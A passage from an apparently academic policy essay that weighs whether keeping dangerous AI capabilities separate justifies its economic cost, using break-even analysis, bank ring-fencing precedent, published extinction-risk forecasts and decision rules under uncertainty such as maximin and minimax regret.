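In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses this feature of extinction to work out how much a society should spend on making AI safer. In an earlier model, Jones weighed the growth AI could bring against its danger. The new model assumes that people will develop AI, and it counts only the interests of people alive today.

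A typical person has an income y over some period and spends x of it on reducing the risk, which leaves c = y − x for everything else. At the end of the period, humanity either dies out, with probability p(x), or survives. The person wants to make the following sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × L

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, and L is the value of the rest of the person's life, discounted because it comes later. Spending one more dollar reduces satisfaction now by u′(c), the value of the last dollar of consumption. It also lowers the risk by a small amount, −p′(x), and so raises the chance of enjoying L. The person should keep spending until the two are equal:

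u′(c) = −p′(x) × L

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives a more useful form:

x/c = [−p′(x) × x/p(x)] × p(x) × [L/(c × u′(c))]

The ratio of spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of remaining life measured as a multiple of consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

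Jones puts rough numbers on all three. Effectiveness is at least 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. The risk is 1%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which Jones takes as a rough lower bound of 1.8% of GDP. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though Jones does not suggest that this was the ideal amount.

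The $10 million figure is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. The figure is less reliable for large risks, because people's wealth limits what they can pay.

Jones then builds a fuller model, with a baseline 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. In this model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP each year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%, and the optimal share averaged 8.1%.

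Spending nothing was best in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, if spending is only a fifth as effective, or if people can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

### A problem with the large figures

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Average income in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so a person who gave up 15.8% of it for ten years would pay about $134,000. In return, their risk of death would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

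The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the working paper of March 2025. The model counts the effect of ten years of spending, which is ten times that of one year, but sets only one year's cost against the value of remaining life. Counting all ten years' cost changes the baseline result. The first dollar then buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend becomes zero. The rough lower bound also falls, from 1.8% of GDP a year to 1.8% of a single year's GDP in total, or 0.18% a year for ten years.

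Jones's condition is sound, and it can still justify a lot of spending if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. At 5%, with the other baseline assumptions unchanged and all ten years of cost included, the first dollar buys about $2.10 of safety, and the best amount to spend is roughly 8% of GDP a year. The case for very large spending depends much more on the probability than Jones's results suggest.

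### The break-even for separation

We can evaluate separation without a full model of spending, using just the break-even risk reduction from the basic inequality, which we can calculate from the premium and the value of a life.

Suppose that separation costs 1% of income for ten years. For the average American, that is $850 a year, or $8,500 in total. At $10 million per life, the break-even risk reduction is

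$8,500 / $10,000,000 = 0.085 percentage points,

or about one chance in 1,200. This is before discounting. Jones discounts by about 1% a year and also allows for people having fewer years left to lose after a decade. On those terms the break-even rises to about 0.12 points.

The result depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill, since each person's risk of death falls by less if some would survive. The table ignores discounting and any damage to survivors.

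| Premium, paid for ten years | Total per person | Break-even if everyone would die | If five in nine would die | If one in a hundred would die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of income | $850 | 0.0085 points | 0.015 points | 0.85 points |
| 1% of income | $8,500 | 0.085 points | 0.15 points | 8.5 points |
| 5% of income | $42,500 | 0.43 points | 0.77 points | 42.5 points |

A 1% premium can easily be worth paying to prevent extinction. It is much harder to justify for a disaster that kills one person in a hundred, because separation would have to lower the probability of that disaster by 8.5 percentage points, and the probability may not be that high to begin with.

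The example in the last section, in which separation lowered the risk by 0.6 points, would pass at a premium of 1%, and even at 5%, if the catastrophe were extinction. But in the versions where separation raised the risk, no premium would be low enough.

It is uncertain whether the premium would be close to 1% of income, which for the United States alone is about $280 billion a year. The losses in computation described earlier are far smaller, so most of a premium that large would have to come from lost discoveries, whose effects can last longer than ten years. Suppose that separation slowed income growth by 0.1 percentage points a year for a decade and that the economy never caught up. Average income would then be about 1% lower permanently. The loss would be about $4,700 per person over the decade and another $25,500 over the following thirty years, which would raise the break-even to about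 0.3 points. If the discoveries were delayed rather than lost, income would catch up and the break-even would stay much lower.

### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar calculation for a set of safeguards. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and focus on nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They argue that the US government should spend much more on prevention even if it cares only about its own citizens.

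Their safeguards would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of this would go to pandemics, for better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that looks for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI safety research and governance would get up to $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley expect all of this to lower the probability of a global catastrophe in the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they value the reduction as follows:

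1. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion.

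The benefits exceed the costs even with these cautious assumptions. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

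The weakness in this estimate is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it could be somewhat too high without changing the answer, because the safeguards break even at about 0.06 points using their values.

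Shulman and Thornley's method also limits what governments should pay. Giving enormous weight to future generations could justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk, but they argue that voters would reject such a policy and that a democratic government could not keep it up. One of their examples is very cautious regulation of technology, which might deprive people of consumer goods and cures for diseases. So separation could pass their test if it were cheap, but they would not want a government to impose it regardless of cost.

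They add that countries can justify more spending together than alone. By their cautious figures, a safeguard that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost. The same reasoning largely applies to separation, because preventing a catastrophe in one country may protect people everywhere.

### Whether other safeguards would buy more

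The second half of premise 3 compares separation with other uses of the same money. One way to compare them is to calculate what each safeguard costs per tenth of a percentage point of risk removed. Both separation rows in the table use invented figures from earlier examples, so the table shows only what the comparison depends on.

| Safeguard | Cost | Risk reduction | Cost per 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
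| Shulman and Thornley's safeguards, minimum effect | $400 billion | 0.1 points | $400 billion |
| The same safeguards, their preferred estimate | $400 billion | 0.5 points | $80 billion |
| Separation at $200 billion | $200 billion | 0.3 points | $67 billion |
| Separation at 1% of US income for ten years | $2.8 trillion | 0.6 points | $470 billion |

Separation compares well with other safeguards when it is cheap, but badly when it slows the whole economy. In either case, it has to beat the best safeguard that still needs money, not just the average one. That safeguard may well be AI safety research, because Shulman and Thornley's budget for it is small. To match separation at $67 billion per tenth of a point, $10 billion of research and governance would have to lower the risk by only 0.015 points.

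If research is that effective, a government should pay for it first, but this isn't a reason to drop separation. Each extra dollar spent on one safeguard usually achieves less than the one before, so at some point the next dollar does more good elsewhere. In Jones's model, spending a year's worth of GDP removes half of the removable risk, and spending the same amount again removes only half of what remains.

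Safeguards also overlap. Suppose separation removes 30% of whatever risk exists. It would cut a 2% risk by 0.6 percentage points. If safety research had already halved the risk to 1%, separation would cut it by only 0.3 points, and each tenth of a point would cost twice as much. But separation might also make research more valuable by giving researchers more time.

Much of the premium also isn't money anyone could spend on something else. If companies stopped separating capabilities, most of the gain would go to their customers and to patients who got new medicines sooner. A government would have to tax some of it before it could pay for more safety research. So premise 3 is fairest to separation if we compare separation with the safeguards a government would actually adopt instead.

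### The British wall between two kinds of banking

Governments have costed separation before, in banking. The largest British banks used to run everyday services, such as current accounts and payments, together with global investment banking. In the 2008 financial crisis, the government rescued failing banks because bankruptcy would have interrupted services that households and small firms depended on. The Independent Commission on Banking's *Final Report* (2011) recommended ring-fencing, which puts the everyday services in a legally separate company with its own capital, though that company can still belong to the same group as the investment bank.

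The commission rejected a complete split because it wanted to keep some benefits of combining the two. Under a ring-fence, customers can still get all their banking from one group, and the two sides can share information and expertise. When both are healthy, the group can move spare capital where it is most useful. A complete split would have cost more, though the commission found mixed evidence on how much more.

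The commission estimated that its reforms, which also required banks to hold more capital, would cost the banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year. At least half of this was the loss of an unofficial subsidy. Investors had lent to big banks cheaply because they expected the government to rescue them, and would charge more without that expectation. Losing the subsidy costs the banks money but doesn't cost society as a whole, because taxpayers no longer carry the risk. The commission put the cost to society at £1 billion to £3 billion a year, or 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP.

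For the benefits, it used the same reasoning as the break-even above. A typical crisis cost about 63% of a year's GDP and had a 4.5% chance of starting in any year, so crises cost about £40 billion a year on average. Dividing the cost of the reforms by this figure gives

£1 billion / £40 billion = 2.5% and £3 billion / £40 billion = 7.5%.

The reforms were therefore worth having if they made crises between 2.5% and 7.5% less likely or less harmful. These are percentages of the existing risk, not percentage points. If the true cost were £6 billion, twice the top estimate, the reforms would only need to achieve a 15% reduction. The commission didn't base its case on these sums, which it considered useful only for rough orders of magnitude. But the sums allowed it to recommend the reforms without knowing exactly how much safer the banks would become.

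Ring-fencing took full effect in January 2019, and its running costs seem to have been near the low end of what officials expected. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, compares two estimates in *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026). In 2013 the Treasury expected operating costs of £400 million to £1.2 billion a year, and in 2022 an independent review led by Sir Keith Skeoch put them at about £500 million. These figures leave out wider costs, such as loans the separated banks may not make.

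The Skeoch review found that ring-fencing had made the large retail banks more resilient and recommended keeping it. It also found the rules inflexible because Parliament had written many of the details into law. In 2025 the government raised the threshold for ring-fencing from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits and exempted banks that do little trading.

A further review, HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), kept the ring-fence but proposed to loosen it again. Growing businesses sometimes need products that a ring-fenced bank can't sell, so they have to move to the part of the banking group outside the ring-fence or to another lender, and may pay more for credit. The Treasury therefore plans to let ring-fenced banks do a limited amount of otherwise forbidden business, which could provide up to £80 billion of finance. This resembles letting vetted laboratories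 use a restricted capability, since both relax a separation where it seems most burdensome.

Some banks asked to lend money across the ring-fence within their own group without holding capital against the risk. The Treasury refused because it decided this would make the two sides depend on each other financially, which ring-fencing is meant to prevent.

In July 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority also proposed, in *CP10/26* (2026), to delete the shared-services rules, which keep the two sides from sharing such things as property management and junior lawyers. Later regulations already require every large bank to keep its critical services running if another part of the group fails, and let it do so through contracts and controls instead of separate staff. The supervisor concluded that the benefit of the old rules had greatly diminished but their cost had not. It expects deletion to save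 the banks £28 million to £170 million a year, probably nearer the lower figure, and intends to decide in 2027.

Mondaq's *UK Ring-Fencing Reform* goes further, arguing that newer rules on capital and on winding up failed banks have largely achieved the purpose of ring-fencing, and that ring-fencing diverts investment from the rest of the economy. The Treasury accepts part of this argument for shared services but not for shared money.

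The same could happen with AI. If researchers find reliable ways to align powerful systems or to detect misuse, separation will prevent less harm than it does today, while scientists will still face refused requests and slower work. Rules that nobody reviews could easily outlast their usefulness. The British reviews are a reasonable model, because they dropped or relaxed particular restrictions and kept the one that still seemed necessary.

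Banking crises have happened often enough for economists to estimate their frequency and average cost, so the commission had data that AI regulators lack. If the risk of extinction from AI is 1%, separation that costs 1% of income for ten years has to remove 8.5% of that risk to be worth the cost, only slightly more than the commission asked of its own reforms. If the risk is 0.1%, separation has to remove 85% of it, and if the risk is below 0.085%, even removing all of it would not be enough.

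## What to do when the probability is small or unknown

Premise 4 is that the added safety from separation outweighs its drawbacks even if the probability of catastrophe is small or unknown. Separation has less risk to remove if the probability is small, and if it is unknown, it is unclear how to weigh the added safety against the drawbacks at all.

### Is the probability low?

Defenders of the insurance argument often concede that a catastrophe is unlikely, but many people who have estimated the probability think it is far from negligible. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people who have shown unusual skill at forecasting) spent months trying to persuade each other. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the groups' estimates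 of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Some people at AI companies give higher figures. In 2021 Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A year later he raised this to more than 10%. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go very badly with AI at 25%, though that outcome is vaguer than extinction. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites had a median of 5% or 10%. Averaging these figures makes little sense because they refer to different events and periods.

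Few of these probabilities are low by ordinary standards. In a world of 8 billion people, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million deaths on average, and even a 0.38% chance amounts to about 30 million.

These estimates may still be too low to justify an expensive form of separation, because they cover most of a century and the premium in the last section paid for only ten years of protection. If the risk were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' median would be about 0.05% per decade. Separation that costs 1% of income has to remove 0.085 percentage points of risk to be worth it, so it wouldn't be worth the cost even if it worked perfectly. At the AI experts' median, it would have to remove about 22% of the decade's risk. But the risk is probably not spread evenly. If half of it fell within the ten years of separation, separation would have to remove about 45% of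 that decade's risk at the superforecasters' median and 6% at the experts'.

### Can anyone defend these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. A car insurer can study past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of past events. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and the high estimates among AI experts are at least 100 times the low ones among superforecasters.

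A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet reliably showing that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. The first method also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher figures. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take up forecasting.

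Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a matter of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it can't use a guess to justify such a sacrifice to the people who have to make it.

One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they have no better data for that prediction. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities let people check who has been consistently right about AI progress. They do, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of progress, but a good record of predicting next year's models is weak evidence of being right about extinction.

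Ignoring risks that can't be measured is also dangerous. In *Uncertainty* (2011), the legal scholar Daniel Farber gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

Another reader raised a problem that matters more for separation. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect it. There is no such baseline for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 3% may already be assuming that developers will restrict the most dangerous capabilities. In that case the risk without separation is higher than 3%, but we can't tell from the forecast how much higher. To apply the basic inequality, we need the difference between the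 risk with separation and the risk without it, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that nobody can justify an estimate of 3% over one of 0.3%. But a government that leaves AI alone is also guessing, because it assumes that intervening would reduce the risk by less than the break-even amount. It needs a way of deciding that doesn't depend on a precise figure.

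### Deciding with a range

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) observes that most real problems are less extreme. For example, regulators may be confident that a probability is between 1% and 5% without knowing where in that range it falls. They can then use break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

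The same method works for separation. Suppose it removes between a tenth and a half of the risk during the ten years people pay for it. The break-even is 0.085 points if the premium is 1% of income and 0.0085 points if it is 0.1%.

| Risk over the decade | Risk reduction | Worth 1% of income? | Worth 0.1% of income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0.1 to 5 points | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.01 to 5 points | Unclear | Yes |
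| 0.01% to 10% | 0.001 to 5 points | Unclear | Unclear |

So the less separation costs, the less anyone needs to know about the risk. Premise 4 is fairly safe for a scheme that withholds a few subjects from the public and costs 0.1% of income or less, but much weaker for one that slows the whole economy.

When the answer is unclear, a cautious person might decide as if the unfavourable end of the range were true, an attitude that *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls ambiguity aversion. This doesn't always favour separation. Someone who is pessimistic about AI will assume a 10% risk and want separation, but someone equally pessimistic about safeguards will assume that separation removes almost none of the risk, or that it raises the risk by driving customers to careless developers.

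### Four rules and one choice

Governments could use several rules to decide whether to keep AI capabilities separate. The table shows a simplified version of this choice, with invented payoffs in trillions of dollars. Combining capabilities in general systems brings more benefits than separating them if AI turns out to be harmless, but leads to catastrophe if AI turns out to be dangerous. Separation prevents that catastrophe completely.

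| Choice | AI is harmless | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Combine | 10 | −1,000 |
| Separate | 6 | 6 |

**Expected value** means multiplying each payoff by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, combining is worth

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 1,000 = 10 − 1,010p,

and separating is always worth 6. The two are equal when p is about 0.4%. A government that believed the median superforecaster's 0.38% would therefore combine, by a narrow margin (6.16 against 6), while one that believed the median AI expert's 3% would separate. The rule gives no answer without a probability. Some people suggest treating the possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them, but Sunstein calls this arbitrary. It also depends on how they describe the possibilities. With one harmless and one dangerous scenario, p is 50%, but if someone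 splits the harmless scenario into nine versions, p falls to 10%.

**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for combining and 6 for separating, so anyone using this rule would separate, even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, illustrates the rule with two offers. The first ends with either $100 or being shot, and the second with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the chances, most people would take the second.

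Gardiner doesn't recommend maximin for every decision. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, he sets four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or any estimate of them is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
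4. The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on the last condition, though they disagree about the others. AI easily meets the third condition and, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, also meets the first. The second is harder to meet because the extra $4 trillion from combining capabilities might include cancer treatments, and few people would say they care little about those.

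***The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*** (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. Sunstein's reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and that the probabilities may be unknown. In 2024 he added a rough test for when to avoid the worst case, in which regulators should ask how much worse it is than the other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by avoiding it. In the table, separation is 4 worse than combining if AI is harmless and 1,006 better if it is dangerous, so Sunstein's test favours separation. But if combining could bring 500 instead of 10, no simple rule would settle the choice, and regulators would have to use their judgement.

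**Cost-effectiveness** means setting a level of safety first and then finding the cheapest way to reach it. A government might decide that the probability of catastrophe must not exceed 0.1%. If combining AI capabilities would break that limit, the government keeps them separate unless a cheaper safeguard also meets the limit. This method avoids having to put a monetary value on survival. However, cost affects only which safeguard the government chooses, not whether it has one, so a badly chosen limit can be ruinously expensive.

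The next table shows what each rule implies if the probability of danger is one in a million, 0.38%, 3% or unknown.

| Rule | One in a million | 0.38% | 3% | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Combine | Combine | Separate | No answer |
| Maximin | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Catastrophic harm principle | Combine | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Cost-effectiveness, limit of 0.1% | Combine | Separate | Separate | No answer |

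Gardiner would use maximin only in the last column. Sunstein's principle leads to separation at 0.38% because he accepts some extra aversion to catastrophe, and counting the catastrophe as 5% worse than its stated payoff is enough to change the expected-value result. All four rules give the same result at 3%, so people who accept the AI experts' median don't need to decide which rule is best.

When the probability is unknown, a government can still use cost-effectiveness if it bases the limit on what a system can do. For example, it could require that no public model give a novice significant help in making a pathogen. Developers can test whether a model meets this standard, though someone still has to judge whether meeting it makes a catastrophe less likely.

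Some economists deny that the last column describes a real situation. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because we can infer those probabilities from their choices. Sunstein replies that one could also calculate probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strange noises, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He still thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of a probability.

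### Why maximin might reject separation

The example assumes that separation always works, but it only makes a catastrophe less likely, which changes the result under maximin. Suppose there is a third possibility, that AI is dangerous and separation fails. The worst outcome is then −1,000 for both options, so they tie under maximin. If the catastrophe leaves survivors who have paid the $4 trillion premium, the worst outcome of separating is −1,004, and combining is better under maximin.

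This is an extreme version of the problem with self-protection in the last section. Gardiner's everyday example, insurance, does fit his principle, because a payout improves the worst outcome and self-protection does not. A defender of the principle could break ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which would favour separation again when the catastrophe is extinction. But if the catastrophe leaves survivors who are poorer for having paid for separation, the worst outcomes are not tied, so the tie-breaker does not apply.

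The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a similar example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. The chemical will also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to animals −5. The worst outcome is −17 if the lake is treated, because it may die anyway, and −12 if it is not. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, which Hansson accepts as the precautionary choice.

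Other writers prefer minimax regret, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best choice in hindsight. The largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule favours treatment. For AI, it favours separation even if separation might fail, because the largest regret is 4 for separating and 1,006 for combining. Minimax regret also counts forgone benefits, which maximin ignores. People who want a cautious rule for separation are therefore better off with minimax regret or Sunstein's test than with maximin.

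### When every option is dangerous

The best-known objection to precaution is that it can forbid everything. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) considers a strong version that requires regulation even if nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He rejects it "because it leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he says precaution might be seen as a plea for "regulatory insurance", but finds that this defence fails for the same reason.

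Separation has several such risks. It could concentrate power in a few companies, deprive defenders of tools that attackers have, or delay a vaccine during a pandemic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and include removing dual-use capabilities among the measures that, with limited exceptions, they expect to make AI more dangerous in the long run. If only a few companies are allowed to hold powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw can affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers can then study the models closely. Society may also neglect other defences and be unprepared if someone steals a model.

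Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For biological weapons, they would restrict access to dangerous materials and equipment, which hinders terrorists whether or not they use AI. This is a good reason to fund such defences first, but it doesn't show that removing virology from public models makes anything worse. Both measures can be in place at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how much one would weaken the other.

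Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. As the Internet Encyclopedia explains, most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and of doing nothing are rarely equal. For example, a small risk to a few companies' profits doesn't cancel a risk of extinction.

The reply works less well when both sides can describe a catastrophe. A dictatorship that uses a restricted AI system to stay in power permanently would also be an existential catastrophe. If both options have a worst outcome of −1,000, maximin gives no reason to prefer either, and people have to ask which catastrophe is more likely. In the earlier example, a 0.2-point increase in the risk of abuse of power cancelled only a third of the benefit of separation. The paralysis objection therefore succeeds against rules that ignore probabilities, but someone who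 compares risks, even roughly, can still reach a decision.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

Expected value has its own difficulty with tiny probabilities of huge payoffs. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, and instead promises Blaise Pascal a fantastic reward the next day if he hands over his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise more. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10^16 that the mugger will deliver 10^18 extra days of happy life, the expected gain is 100 days, which is surely worth more than the wallet.

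Arguments about extinction can take the same form. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, a safeguard that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. This reasoning would justify almost any restriction, on AI or anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's original wager, that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs anything one gives up by believing. The same reasoning supports the opposite policy equally well, since there may be one chance in a trillion that separation itself causes extinction.

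An obvious solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends this and sets his own threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at one in 10,000 because that was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, and such a man doesn't worry about dying that day.

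Monton's threshold wouldn't exclude any estimate mentioned so far. Buffon's would exclude a risk reduction of 0.0085 percentage points, the break-even for the lowest separation premium, if it were applied to the reduction in risk rather than to the risk itself. It shouldn't be applied that way, because small reductions add up. A hundred safeguards that each removed 0.005 points would together remove half a percentage point, and a government that ignored each one as too small would give up all of that protection.

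Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every way of weighing tiny probabilities against enormous benefits has some unwelcome consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life, but the chance of receiving it is less than one in 10^21, so the person almost certainly dies at once.

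The person must either refuse a trade that offers ten times as much for a tiny extra risk, accept the final ticket, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than the start. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options hard to accept, so people who reject Pascal's mugging have no fully satisfying theory to replace expected value.

The case for separation doesn't depend on solving this paradox. A risk of 0.38% or 3% is far larger than one in 10^16, and the break-even figures in the last section counted only people alive today. The mugging becomes a fair objection when a defender of separation responds to evidence of a far lower risk by saying that the future is so valuable that any risk is too high.

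### Weitzman's unlimited premium

The economist Martin Weitzman found that extreme outcomes can dominate a calculation even outside thought experiments like Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 article on climate change, he asked how much society should pay to guard against disasters worse than any on record. Because people have little data about such disasters, they can't rule them out, and the probability of a very large loss may fall slowly as the loss gets larger. Statisticians call this a fat tail.

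Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a probability of 10%, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it one-fifth as likely.

| Loss | Probability | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | $0.1 trillion |
| $10 trillion | 2% | $0.2 trillion |
| $100 trillion | 0.4% | $0.4 trillion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.08% | $0.8 trillion |

Each row adds twice as much to the average loss as the row before, so the average has no upper limit. If each loss were instead one-hundredth as likely as the next smaller one, each row would add a tenth as much as the row before, and the average would be about $0.11 trillion.

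Weitzman's argument is about welfare, so it applies even though a real economy can't lose more than it has. In the standard model of a cautious society, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Combined with a fat tail, this makes the expected benefit of protecting future consumption infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything it has now. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He took it as a warning that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be badly misleading when it leaves out the extremes, and he didn't recommend unlimited spending.

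The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people regard near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Nobody behaves as if they believed this, since people accept small risks of death to save a few minutes on a journey. The same assumptions would require unlimited spending on any other hazard with a small chance of wiping out consumption. Nordhaus added that society can often learn about a danger and change course before the worst happens.

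Nordhaus's case against unlimited spending is the more convincing one. Jones's finite value for a life, for instance, is enough to keep the best amount of spending finite. Sunstein also describes a society that faces many catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and others that are very bad but not catastrophic and have up to a 90% chance of happening. If it spends all it can on the first catastrophic hazard, it may have nothing left for the others.

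Weitzman's warning still applies to AI, perhaps more than to climate change. A study that considered only typical accidents, such as a data leak or a faulty product, would miss most of the possible harm. Nordhaus's hope that society will learn in time is least justified for a system that improves quickly and resists correction.

### Certain benefits and speculative harms

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risk. He says that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, that experts disagree about whether the danger exists, and that regulation would hinder progress. He would put off the decision until regulators know more.

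In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to act on the existential risk from AI. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle now applies beyond the environment. They compare AI with the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when a representative of small island states said of waiting for conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They stress that "cost-effective" means finding the least expensive way to reduce the danger, and that states needn't first show that the benefits exceed the costs.

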